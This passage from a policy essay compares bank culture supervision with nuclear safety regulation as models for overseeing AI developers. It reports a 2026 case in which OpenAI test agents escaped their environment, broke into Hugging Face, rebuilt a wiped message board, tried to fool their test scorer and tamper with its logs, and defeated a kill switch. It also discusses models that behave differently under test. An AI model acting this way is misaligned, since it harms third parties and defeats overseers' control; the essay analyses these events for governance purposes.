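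APRA (2018) feared that the habits the panel had described would undermine the bank's attempt to change them. It therefore accepted an enforceable undertaking, a written promise that a court can enforce, which the bank offered under section 18A of the Banking Act (APRA, *Enforceable Undertaking*, 2018). Because the bank had agreed to make the changes, APRA did not have to prove that the bank's culture had broken a rule. This partly avoids the difficulty Raaijmakers raised about acting on qualitative evidence alone. In practice, the bank had little choice but to agree, because a critical report was about to appear.

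The bank had to agree a remedial action plan with APRA within 60 days. For each recommendation, the plan had to set out measurable steps, a timetable and the executives responsible. The bank also had to report by 30 June 2018 on how the findings had affected executives' pay, and to give significant weight to progress on the plan when assessing their performance.

APRA imposed a capital add-on, which required Commonwealth Bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital against operational risk until it had repaired named weaknesses. Under APRA's rules, a bank multiplies the add-on by 12.5 and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets, the total of its assets and other exposures adjusted for risk. Commonwealth Bank calculated that its risk-weighted assets would rise from A$440.8 billion to A$453.3 billion. Its highest-quality capital stayed at A$45.9 billion, so the ratio of that capital to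 risk-weighted assets fell from 10.4% to 10.1%.

The A$1 billion add-on was only about 2% of the bank's highest-quality capital, which a bank of this size could easily bear. Unlike a fine, it required no payment to APRA. But the add-on had no end date. The bank could ask APRA to remove all or part of it only when it could show that it had kept its promises. Until then, investors could see that APRA was not satisfied.

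The bank appointed Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM, as independent reviewer with APRA's approval. Promontory reported to APRA every three months and issued 13 reports in all. Its first report, *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2018), described the task as checking whether the bank was complying with the undertaking.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
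| 30 April 2018 | APRA accepts the bank's enforceable undertaking |
| 1 May 2018 | APRA publishes the panel's report and announces the A$1 billion add-on |
| 29 June 2018 | The bank announces that APRA has endorsed its remedial action plan |
| 20 November 2020 | APRA halves the add-on to A$500 million |
| 30 September 2021 | Promontory's final report on the plan confirms that the bank has carried out every recommendation |
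| July 2022 | Promontory reports that the bank has completed a further period of embedding the changes |
| 30 September 2022 | APRA removes the rest of the add-on |

When APRA (2020) halved the add-on, it relied on its own checks of risk management, pay and risk culture as well as on Promontory's reports. It thought the bank still had much to do to extend the improvements to the whole group. APRA (2022) removed the rest of the add-on once it was satisfied that the changes were sustainable. The add-on had lasted almost four and a half years, far longer than the inquiry.

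According to Banking Day's *CBA completes remedial action plan*, Promontory called the programme one of the most comprehensive reforms of corporate culture in recent Australian memory. It added that the bank had completed only the "short game" and still had to prove the improvements would last.

Commonwealth Bank later commissioned Promontory to check whether the results of its Remedial Action Plan had lasted, although it was not required to, according to the bank's *CBA Remedial Action Plan sustainability review* (2026). Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concluded that the bank had sustained the results and no longer showed the cultural traits that the panel had criticised. It also warned that financial success could make the bank complacent again.

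This evidence is useful but limited. Promontory relied on information from the bank and meetings with its representatives, though its staff also observed several risk committees. It was in effect reviewing a programme it had already approved, this time working for the bank instead of APRA. It wrote that customers' experience would be the real test of success, but its published summary contains no figures on how customers have fared.

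### Applying the findings to other firms

APRA also used the report to put pressure on the rest of the industry. In May 2018 it told all the institutions it regulates that they should consider whether they had similar problems. It asked 36 of the largest banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess themselves, and required the boards of the largest institutions to review and endorse their institutions' submissions.

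In July 2019 APRA imposed capital add-ons of A$500 million each on three other large banks, National Australia Bank, Westpac and ANZ, because of weaknesses they had reported in their self-assessments. It removed National Australia Bank's add-on in March 2024 (APRA, 2024). APRA gave Westpac a second A$500 million add-on in December 2019, halved the total in July 2024 (APRA, 2024), and later lifted the rest after what Broker News' *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul* described as a six-year overhaul. But FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ* reported that APRA had doubled ANZ's add-on to A$1 billion by 2025.

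Despite DNB's doubts, the Australian banks' admissions suggest that self-assessment can work better when a regulator has published a detailed account of a competitor's failings, because directors then know what to look for. The Australian banks also knew that APRA's supervisors would read their answers. However, a bank that admits a weakness and has to hold more capital as a result may be less frank the next time.

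APRA has since surveyed employees directly about risk culture, starting with a pilot among general insurers in 2021. A survey can reveal differences that a board's self-assessment would miss. When Laker and colleagues ran a survey at Commonwealth Bank, 95% of executive general managers believed the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, but only 68% of middle managers agreed. Like the British and Irish surveys, this one recorded what people believed and could not show how the bank would have treated someone who reported misconduct.

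### Compared with the Dutch method

DNB's psychologists can examine a board before it has made a serious mistake and watch its members interact. The Australian panel started from known failures and worked backwards, mainly through documents and interviews. It could therefore cite audit reports and missed deadlines that the bank could hardly dispute, while DNB often has to rely on its examiners' judgement. DNB's confidentiality may help directors speak openly, but APRA published the panel's report, so other banks could learn from it. The inquiry covered only one bank and took eight months from announcement to publication, a long time by the standards of AI development. DNB had completed dozens of examinations by 2015. Such an inquiry also begins only after a firm has harmed people, such as the unemployed customers who bought insurance against job loss.

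## The case for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised

DNB and APRA could examine banks' culture because they already had legal powers to supervise banks. A government that wanted to examine an AI developer's culture would probably need similar powers first. Wills argues that governments should have such powers, though for reasons that have little to do with culture.

### When supervision is justified

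Wills treats supervision as a last resort in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the article his shorter post summarises. He observes that supervisors have real power, sometimes with little accountability, but often use it effectively. He would allow supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the government's objective, supervision can achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.

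Wills claims that only supervision can reduce the danger of immense harm from frontier AI without losing the benefits of innovation. The technology changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a strict rule might hold back useful work needlessly. He also doubts that lawsuits after the event can deal with harm to a whole society, for instance if someone used a model to develop a weapon. Supervisors could start by watching and learning, then tighten their demands if they found serious risks or wrongdoing. Governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs in this way, and companies in those industries, like AI developers, know more than the state.

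It is hard to prove that nothing else would work. A government could instead combine a few fixed duties, such as reporting incidents and submitting to outside tests, with liability for harm. Wills's claim is most convincing for models that a company uses internally but has not released. A rule that applies when a product goes on sale does not cover these models, and outsiders may not know they exist.

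Critics also doubt that supervision could work. Two professors at the Wharton business school have proposed a supervisor for AI developers, modelled on bank supervision and funded by industry fees. A blogger attacks the idea in A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), pointing out that bank examiners failed to prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic. In the blogger's view, the examiners overlooked the elementary error of borrowing short-term and lending long-term. The blogger also expects officials to leak companies' secrets or lose them to Chinese spies. The post is a polemic, but it identifies a weakness in the case for supervision, which is that officials who can see everything may still fail to understand it or act on it. Wills himself warns that supervisors would be a target for hackers and might obstruct useful innovations, but he considers these problems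 manageable.

Governments also guarantee banks in a way that they have not guaranteed AI developers. Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe bank supervision as a way of sharing the management of risk. Bankers handle risks day to day, but the government cannot escape the remaining risk because of its guarantees. This gives officials an obvious reason to look inside a bank. Wills's supporters could reply that a serious AI accident would harm the public with or without a guarantee. But the same is true of accidents at chemical plants, so this reply supports strict oversight of some kind without showing that it should resemble bank supervision.

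### The powers Wills proposes

Under Wills's scheme, developers would begin by sending supervisors regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors would ask for more whenever something worried them. At first they would mainly spread good practice, telling one developer about precautions that had worked at another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay the release of a model, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. In the full article, they could also undo a release. Supervisors could also space out releases to give institutions that public safety depends on time to prepare.

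An AI developer largely decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release, following a policy that it wrote. Wills wants an official to take part in that decision on the public's behalf. He would limit the official to the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators, because he expects supervisors to take on more duties and be distracted from their main purpose.

The power to delay a developer's product is in some ways stronger than the capital add-on that APRA imposed on Commonwealth Bank, which the bank could easily bear. A developer forced to postpone its main product for six months could lose customers to competitors. That threat would make executives listen, but a mistaken delay would also do more damage than a mistaken add-on.

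### Why finance may teach more than nuclear power

Bennett develops Wills's argument in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, finished in October 2025 or later. He calls his model "dedicated continuous supervision". It is continuous because officials collect information all the time rather than waiting for scheduled inspections. Large American banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and Federal Reserve staff meet regularly with the banks' managers. It is dedicated because each large firm has its own team of officials. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

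Bennett thinks finance is a better guide to regulating AI than nuclear power, which people often think of when they imagine strict regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Bennett gives five reasons for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised.

Companies learn to satisfy predictable reporting requirements while defeating their purpose, as financial firms often have. A supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for. Bennett says he does not know what makes this problem worse in some industries than in others, or whether AI has those features, but the money at stake gives developers a motive to do the same.

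His second reason is that some firms are too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand. He considers large financial firms more complex than nuclear plants. AI developers are also large companies, and even specialists understand their products poorly.

Third, conditions can deteriorate quickly and without warning. The danger in nuclear power is somewhat more concentrated around new plants and designs, although accidents also happen in routine operation. Banks can get into trouble at any time. AI developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but Bennett expects the worst risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced models in its own research. Those models might escape the company's control or tamper with their successors before any inspection timed to the release.

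Supervision of this kind is expensive, so it also makes sense only where accidents could do great harm and there are few firms to supervise. Bennett takes it for granted that AI risks are at least roughly as large as those in finance and nuclear power, and a reader who doubts this will not accept his conclusion. By his count, the United States has 54 nuclear plants, eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision, and three to six frontier AI companies. That last number could grow if powerful models became cheaper to build.

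Nuclear power, like banking, involves high stakes and a small number of firms, so Bennett's preference for finance as the model depends mostly on how opaque banks are and how fast they change. He also notes that nuclear inspectors work at the plant because the equipment is there, whereas an official can read a bank's documents from anywhere. One American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, stations staff permanently at banks, while British regulators generally do not. Bennett expects AI supervisors to work mostly remotely, but says they should study a model's inner workings on the developer's premises for security.

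This is a sensible argument about how to organise inspections, but it is weaker as an argument that AI needs them. Bennett infers the reasons for supervision from the industries that have it, and concedes that those industries may be supervised more because of political history than because of need. Nuclear accidents, for example, attract unusual public attention. Banking and nuclear power also have agreed measures of risk, which AI lacks. Bennett thinks the lack of such measures makes flexible supervision more necessary, because nobody knows enough to write good rules.

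An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) also calls finance a better analogy for AI than nuclear technology. It contrasts nuclear arms control, where states ran the weapons programmes and inspectors could identify the sites, with the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The article therefore supports international standards for AI more than it supports having bank-style examiners supervise a developer.

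### Other proposals borrowed from finance

Some reformers would copy other parts of financial regulation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private body that all American frontier developers would have to join. It would write and enforce rules under a government agency, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American stockbrokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have backed versions of the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the capital buffers that banks hold. Developers would have to add safeguards, such as network isolation and independent audits, as the potential damage from a model increased, and the requirements would tighten further when capabilities surged across the industry.

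Mehta estimates that potential damage by multiplying the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many users and systems it can affect. This formula leaves officials less discretion than Wills would give them. Thomas's examiners would have more, since they would audit a developer's practices from selecting training data to monitoring models after release. Neither Mehta's scheme nor Thomas's requires anyone to examine how executives respond to disagreement.

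### From supervising a company to examining its culture

Wills would let supervisors observe internal meetings, but his post does not mention culture. Bennett notes briefly that a team that stays with one company gets to know its internal culture and key people, but he treats this as useful background and does not propose that officials assess culture. Applying the Dutch method to AI developers therefore requires a further argument.

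Part of that argument concerns what the law should regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. If the state regulates the company, it is natural to ask how the company makes decisions. But the law could still limit officials to examining the company's formal procedures.

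Bennett's account of bank supervision offers a better starting point. Bank supervisors mostly check whether a firm manages its risks properly, and leave the management itself to the firm. He would have AI supervisors also start by auditing a developer's procedures, and repeat a safety test themselves if necessary when its result is surprising. Those procedures work only if employees notice problems and are willing to report them, and managers are willing to stop work that is behind schedule. An official can confirm from a document that engineers are allowed to halt a test, but not whether an engineer who did so would regret it. DNB made the same point about bank boards.

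Supervisors also depend on the company for their information. Bennett points out that even a large team can read only a fraction of what a company produces, and relies on the company's staff to select and summarise the rest. Financial firms forbid employees to discuss business on private messaging services so that supervisors can read their messages, but colleagues can still talk in person. If employees have learned not to put their doubts in writing, a supervisor with full access to the files will find nothing alarming in them. A supervisor who knows how freely people speak at a company can judge how far to trust its reports. This is probably the strongest reason to examine culture, because it applies even to a supervisor who cares only about the technical risks.

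Federal Reserve staff already ask similar questions. Bennett gives the example of an examiner who asks a bank's managers, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The answer may reveal whether anyone objected, which DNB also tries to learn when it reconstructs a board's decision. An AI supervisor could ask the same about a decision to release a model after an ambiguous test result. Because there is no agreed measure of safety, that decision would depend largely on how the executives weighed the evidence.

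The small number of developers makes this kind of supervision practical. A team the size of DNB's could examine every American frontier developer each year and compare them with one another, although it would also need people who understand AI research.

All of this gives a supervisor good reason to find out how people at an AI developer behave. But the supervisor might misinterpret the behaviour, and supervision might not improve the company. The argument also assumes that culture contributes to accidents at AI developers, as it seems to have done at Commonwealth Bank.

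### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

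Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. He wants a court to order changes at the company, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Reuters described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

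OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. Bonta could also win without proving his claim about culture, because he is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A judge could find that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards, or had misled the public about them, without deciding why.

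Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If similar incidents happen at companies with different cultures, the cause may be technical. But the companies may share a habit of moving too fast, just as many of Commonwealth Bank's faults were common among Australian banks.

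The best evidence of a cultural problem at OpenAI is how its staff handled an early warning. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a UN scientific panel, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they had set up there. The agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

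That is easier to say in hindsight. The engineers may have been under pressure to keep the tests running, or had no obvious person to tell. They may also have seen a few odd connections and thought them harmless, because nothing quite like this had happened before. An examiner could investigate as DNB does, by asking who saw the traffic, whom they told and what consequences they would have faced for stopping the tests. A technical inspector with access to the network records might have discovered the traffic sooner, but could not have learned from them why the people who saw it carried on.

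OpenAI also had safeguards on paper. When Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a summary of a Politico article in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the committee reviewed the July tests, an examiner would want to know whether its members had raised objections. If it did not, its remit may be at fault, which would be a governance problem.

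The case supports Wills's argument for routine access more than it supports the claim about culture. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. When he sued in November, his office was still complaining that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A supervisor with Wills's powers could have asked about unexplained traffic in May, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

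Wills's test of necessity applies to culture as well. If technical inspections and better formal controls would prevent such incidents, officials have no need to study how executives behave. Studying behaviour is also more subjective, and American bank regulators are retreating from findings about governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose more formal controls, under which developers would name the person responsible for each important decision, record any objections before it takes effect, and eventually give an outside supervisor authority to stop it. They note that outside evaluators can currently warn a developer but cannot stop it. They would also have developers publish how many decisions changed after someone objected. Outsiders could then learn something about how a company treats dissent without having a psychologist observe its board. But they warn that a company could add the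 objections to the record after it had made up its mind. To detect that, a supervisor would have to interview the people who had objected, and they would have to feel safe enough to answer honestly.

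## The case for nuclear methods, and which approach is faster

The case for using nuclear methods rather than bank-style supervision starts from harm that nobody can undo. Commonwealth Bank could refund the unemployed customers who had bought useless insurance, and governments have often rescued failing banks, though at great expense. Nobody could recover the radioactive material that escaped from the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. An AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control might be just as hard to retrieve. The nuclear industry has long had to prevent such accidents rather than learn from each one as it happens. It has also had almost half a century since the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania to study how well-trained people come to overlook warnings.

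### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there, compared AI developers with nuclear plants in his Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. He therefore knew well how the company assessed its models, but he was describing one company, mostly from his own experience.

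Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His examples included the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He thought an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

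Robinson wanted developers to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do". At OpenAI he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing, so he included finance among the fields that AI developers should learn from. His essay supports hiring people from hazardous industries more than choosing nuclear regulation over bank supervision.

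According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* adds that he worried about models that can detect a test and may behave differently in real use. Nuclear engineers have no ready answer to this, because a reactor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Their experience applies better to the people who run the tests, who may be tired, rushed or too confident.

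Robinson blamed OpenAI's pace for its failure to change from within. He and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting", he wrote, that they rarely had time to consider major changes, let alone make them. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come partly from outside the company. He wanted the debate to cover the culture inside AI companies as well as rules and laws, but he did not specify what the incentives should be. A supervisor could supply one, though Robinson did not propose that officials examine how executives behave.

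OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin notes that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's safety tests. That is some evidence that OpenAI can stop when it sees a danger. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided how to respond to the results, whereas a nuclear operator also has to satisfy a regulator.

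Robinson and OpenAI differ mainly over how bad the next failures will be. A company can reasonably learn by trial and error while its errors are small, and the incidents of 2026 were serious but containable. Robinson expected later ones to be worse. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar warning, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the concern a "distraction". Huang pointed to companies' civil and criminal liability for rogue agents, although he also said that laboratories with unsafe experiments would have to shut down. Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use, so he has a strong interest in developers continuing their work. Liability also works poorly against the harm Robinson feared, because no court could reverse it and perhaps no company could pay for it.

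### How the nuclear industry deals with culture

International experts brought the term "safety culture" into general use after Chernobyl. US regulators gave the idea more weight after a near miss at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The owner had let acid deposits build up for years while it kept the plant running. In 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made safety culture part of its routine oversight.

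The NRC's resident inspectors work at a plant full time and can enter the control room without notice. When inspectors find a fault, they also record any habit that contributed to it, such as ignoring a procedure or failing to act on an earlier report. A single finding means little, but if the same habit keeps appearing, the NRC can raise it with the company. The NRC's evidence about culture is therefore tied to a specific valve, procedure or missed repair, which makes it harder to dispute than an impression from a board meeting.

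In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement with nine traits of a good safety culture: leaders' commitment to safety, finding and fixing problems, personal accountability, sound work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, effective communication, respect, and a questioning attitude. The industry's version adds decision-making as a tenth. The statement is not a rule, so the NRC cannot fine a company just for lacking one of these traits. But the traits give inspectors, managers and workers a shared vocabulary, and they apply to everyone at a plant, whereas DNB concentrates on leaders.

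A supervisor could use most of these traits at an AI developer with little change. A questioning attitude, for example, means people keep challenging conditions that look normal, in case something is wrong. At OpenAI, an assessor looking for this trait would ask whether anyone had felt responsible for tracing the unauthorised network traffic that engineers noticed in May 2026. Many employees at AI developers already know the trait by other names, since security engineers also learn to be suspicious of odd connections.

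The NRC grades each plant by its inspection findings and by indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. If a plant's grade falls far enough, the NRC expects the owner to have outside specialists assess its safety culture. NRC inspectors then check that assessment and do their own. APRA treated Commonwealth Bank in a similar way, but the NRC can step in after a series of faults that have not yet harmed anyone. DNB can start even earlier because it does not have to wait for a technical failure.

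American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and give the company a confidential rating, which can affect its insurance premiums. A visiting shift manager knows from experience where colleagues cut corners, and few government officials have that knowledge.

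Peer review would be harder to arrange among AI developers. When American utilities founded INPO, most of them had regional monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew. Each also realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same reason to worry about each other's accidents, but they compete for customers and researchers, and neither would readily let the other's engineers watch it train a model. A government supervisor could pass lessons between them, as Wills proposes, without naming the source, though the details might sometimes identify the company.

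A more basic objection is that nuclear safety rests on well-understood physics, yet accidents have still happened. Engineers can specify what a pump must withstand, then install a second pump in case the first fails. AI developers do not understand their products nearly as well. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by a physicist who worked for six years at a firm whose products included missile guidance systems. The physicist thinks people trying to write comparable specifications for advanced AI are wasting their time, but sees some truth in the comparison with high-reliability engineering and treats it as an indictment of OpenAI and others racing to build advanced AI.

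Backup systems also assume that one failure does not cause the next. Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent may try to disable the remaining safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, reports that the agents worked for days on ways to trick the program that scored their tests, and tried to tamper with its logs. Several safeguards might therefore fail together if the agents found a weakness common to all of them. This is a reason to copy nuclear habits, such as reporting anything odd and stopping when in doubt, before copying nuclear engineering.

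### How quickly problems come to light

Whether bank or nuclear supervision is faster depends on whether the measure is the time taken to discover a problem, to report on its causes, or to change how people behave. Resident inspectors are better placed to discover problems early because they are at the plant every day, while DNB may not visit a given firm for years. At Commonwealth Bank, auditors first issued a red report on the anti-money-laundering controls in 2013, and APRA announced its inquiry four years later.

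However, people on site can still miss problems. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout the years when the acid was eating into the reactor lid. OpenAI's engineers, who were closer to their systems than any official could be, also missed what was happening.

Accounts differ on how long the problem went unnoticed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents hacked through several systems for two months before anyone understood what they were doing. The two-month figure is probably the better guide to how long the problem lasted, because it appeared after OpenAI had published its own report, which covers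 the whole period.

The attack on Hugging Face itself moved much faster than any supervisor could. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, roughly one every 12 seconds, and they had developed a general way of cheating on their test within four hours. A psychologist visiting once a year could not have caught this, and neither could a resident inspector reading records by hand. Only automatic monitoring could have raised an alarm in time. People still have to act on an alarm, though, and OpenAI's staff had weeks to act on the unexplained traffic in May.

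### How long a report takes

The Commonwealth Bank inquiry was announced on 28 August 2017. APRA released a progress report 157 days later, on 1 February 2018. The panel's final report came on 30 April, 245 days after the announcement, and APRA published it the next day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and a much later major model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, 229 days apart. If a government had announced a similar inquiry of the same length into Anthropic on the day Opus 4.6 was released, the panel would have reported 16 days after the release of Opus 5.5.

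DNB is much faster. According to FINSIA, DNB's examiners need about two months before they observe the board, so an examination that began on 5 February would have reached that stage in early April. DNB saves time by examining a narrower subject and giving the results to the board in private. It also has a legal right to information, and its examiners can draw on colleagues who already supervise the firm. A new AI supervisor would lack DNB's experience and contacts, so its first examinations would probably take longer.

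A nuclear plant with serious problems can wait longer for a full assessment than Commonwealth Bank did. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a generator part weighing about 500 tons fell during a lift in March 2013 and killed a worker. The NRC placed the plant under much stricter oversight in March 2015, after it had also found poor flood protection there. A large inspection, which covered safety culture, began about ten months later, in early 2016. The owner used part of that time to investigate its own failings. Resident inspectors were at the plant throughout, so the NRC did not rely on the large inspection to learn whether the reactors were safe from day to day.

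The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was quicker than any of these. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a 91-page report on the week of 7–13 July, published on 26 August, 44 days after that week ended. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. According to Mother Jones, it invited them back twice, and they spent a total of six days there.

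They could work this fast partly because they asked a narrow question. They used the AI agents' messages and other records to study what the agents did and why, but did not investigate how OpenAI's managers had made decisions. They also had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Wijk found that these other agents too readily believed the reasoning of the agents they were analysing.

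OpenAI's own report, published at the same time, did little to fill the gap. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that it contained hardly any reflection on the company's decision-making or safety culture. The 44 days show that outsiders can quickly establish much of what a group of AI agents did. Finding out why engineers carried on with the tests would have required interviewing people who might fear for their jobs, and DNB's experience suggests such people need time before they will talk.

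Later assessments of OpenAI's models may take longer. Apollo Research is one of four outside groups that OpenAI has since invited in. It plans to work inside the company for four months, about twice as long as DNB spends before it observes a board.

The comparison with Anthropic's releases also makes culture examinations look more outdated than they are. A safety test of Opus 4.6 is of little use for judging Opus 5.5, but the same executives may have approved both. If they tend to dismiss doubts about a launch, a report on that habit will still be useful after the next launch. Some of the faults APRA identified at Commonwealth Bank in 2015 were still there when the panel arrived two years later. A supervisor could examine a developer's leaders once a year, whatever its release schedule, and leave urgent questions about a particular model to technical staff.

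### How long change takes

Commonwealth Bank took about three years and five months from the publication of the panel's report to carry out all the recommendations. APRA removed the last of the capital add-on a year later. The NRC tightened its oversight of Arkansas Nuclear One and returned the plant to normal oversight about three years and three months later, in June 2018. This is only one case from each industry, and both organisations had to repair systems and equipment as well as habits. But the two cases don't support the claim that banks change faster than nuclear plants.

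| Case | Time to findings | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch examination | About two months, then a board meeting and feedback | Varies; one management team admitted a problem within weeks |
| Commonwealth Bank inquiry | 245 days from announcement to final report | 3 years 5 months to carry out the recommendations |
| Arkansas Nuclear One | About 10 months from stricter oversight to the start of the main inspection | 3 years 3 months from stricter to normal oversight |
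| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack | 44 days from the end of the week studied | Did not examine management |

DNB's shorter examinations do not necessarily lead to quicker change. A board may admit within weeks that it listens badly, then take years to improve. DNB keeps its examinations confidential, so they cannot be compared with the Australian and American cases.

An AI developer might change sooner than a bank with tens of thousands of employees and many old computer systems, because it is smaller and its leaders can reorganise a team in a week. But Robinson describes colleagues who were too busy to consider major changes, which suggests that a developer might not change sooner. If a developer took as long as Commonwealth Bank did to carry out its recommendations, the work could last more than five times as long as the interval between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5.

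With change this slow, it matters a great deal what a company may do in the meantime. Commonwealth Bank stayed open while it fixed its problems, but had to hold more capital. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years, until March 2004, while its owner replaced the reactor lid and worked on the plant's safety culture, and it could not restart without the NRC's approval. If Robinson is right about irreversible harm, this is the strongest reason to borrow from nuclear regulators, because officials who can halt an activity do not need a company's culture to improve quickly. But two years without training new models could put an AI developer out of business, and its competitors might carry on with the same habits.

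## The case against letting supervisors judge culture

An official who can halt a company's work can do great damage by misjudging the company, and people's behaviour is easier to misjudge than a measurement. Sceptics of culture supervision therefore want officials to act only on evidence that a firm can check. American bank regulators moved a long way towards this view in 2025 and 2026. They made it much harder for an examiner to force a bank to change because of how it is run, though they did not single out culture.

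### Findings that a firm cannot easily contest

A bank can challenge a finding about its capital by redoing the calculation, but it can challenge a finding about its directors only by setting its own impression against the examiner's. Because findings are confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials judge similar boards alike, and a bank cannot cite another bank's treatment in its own defence.

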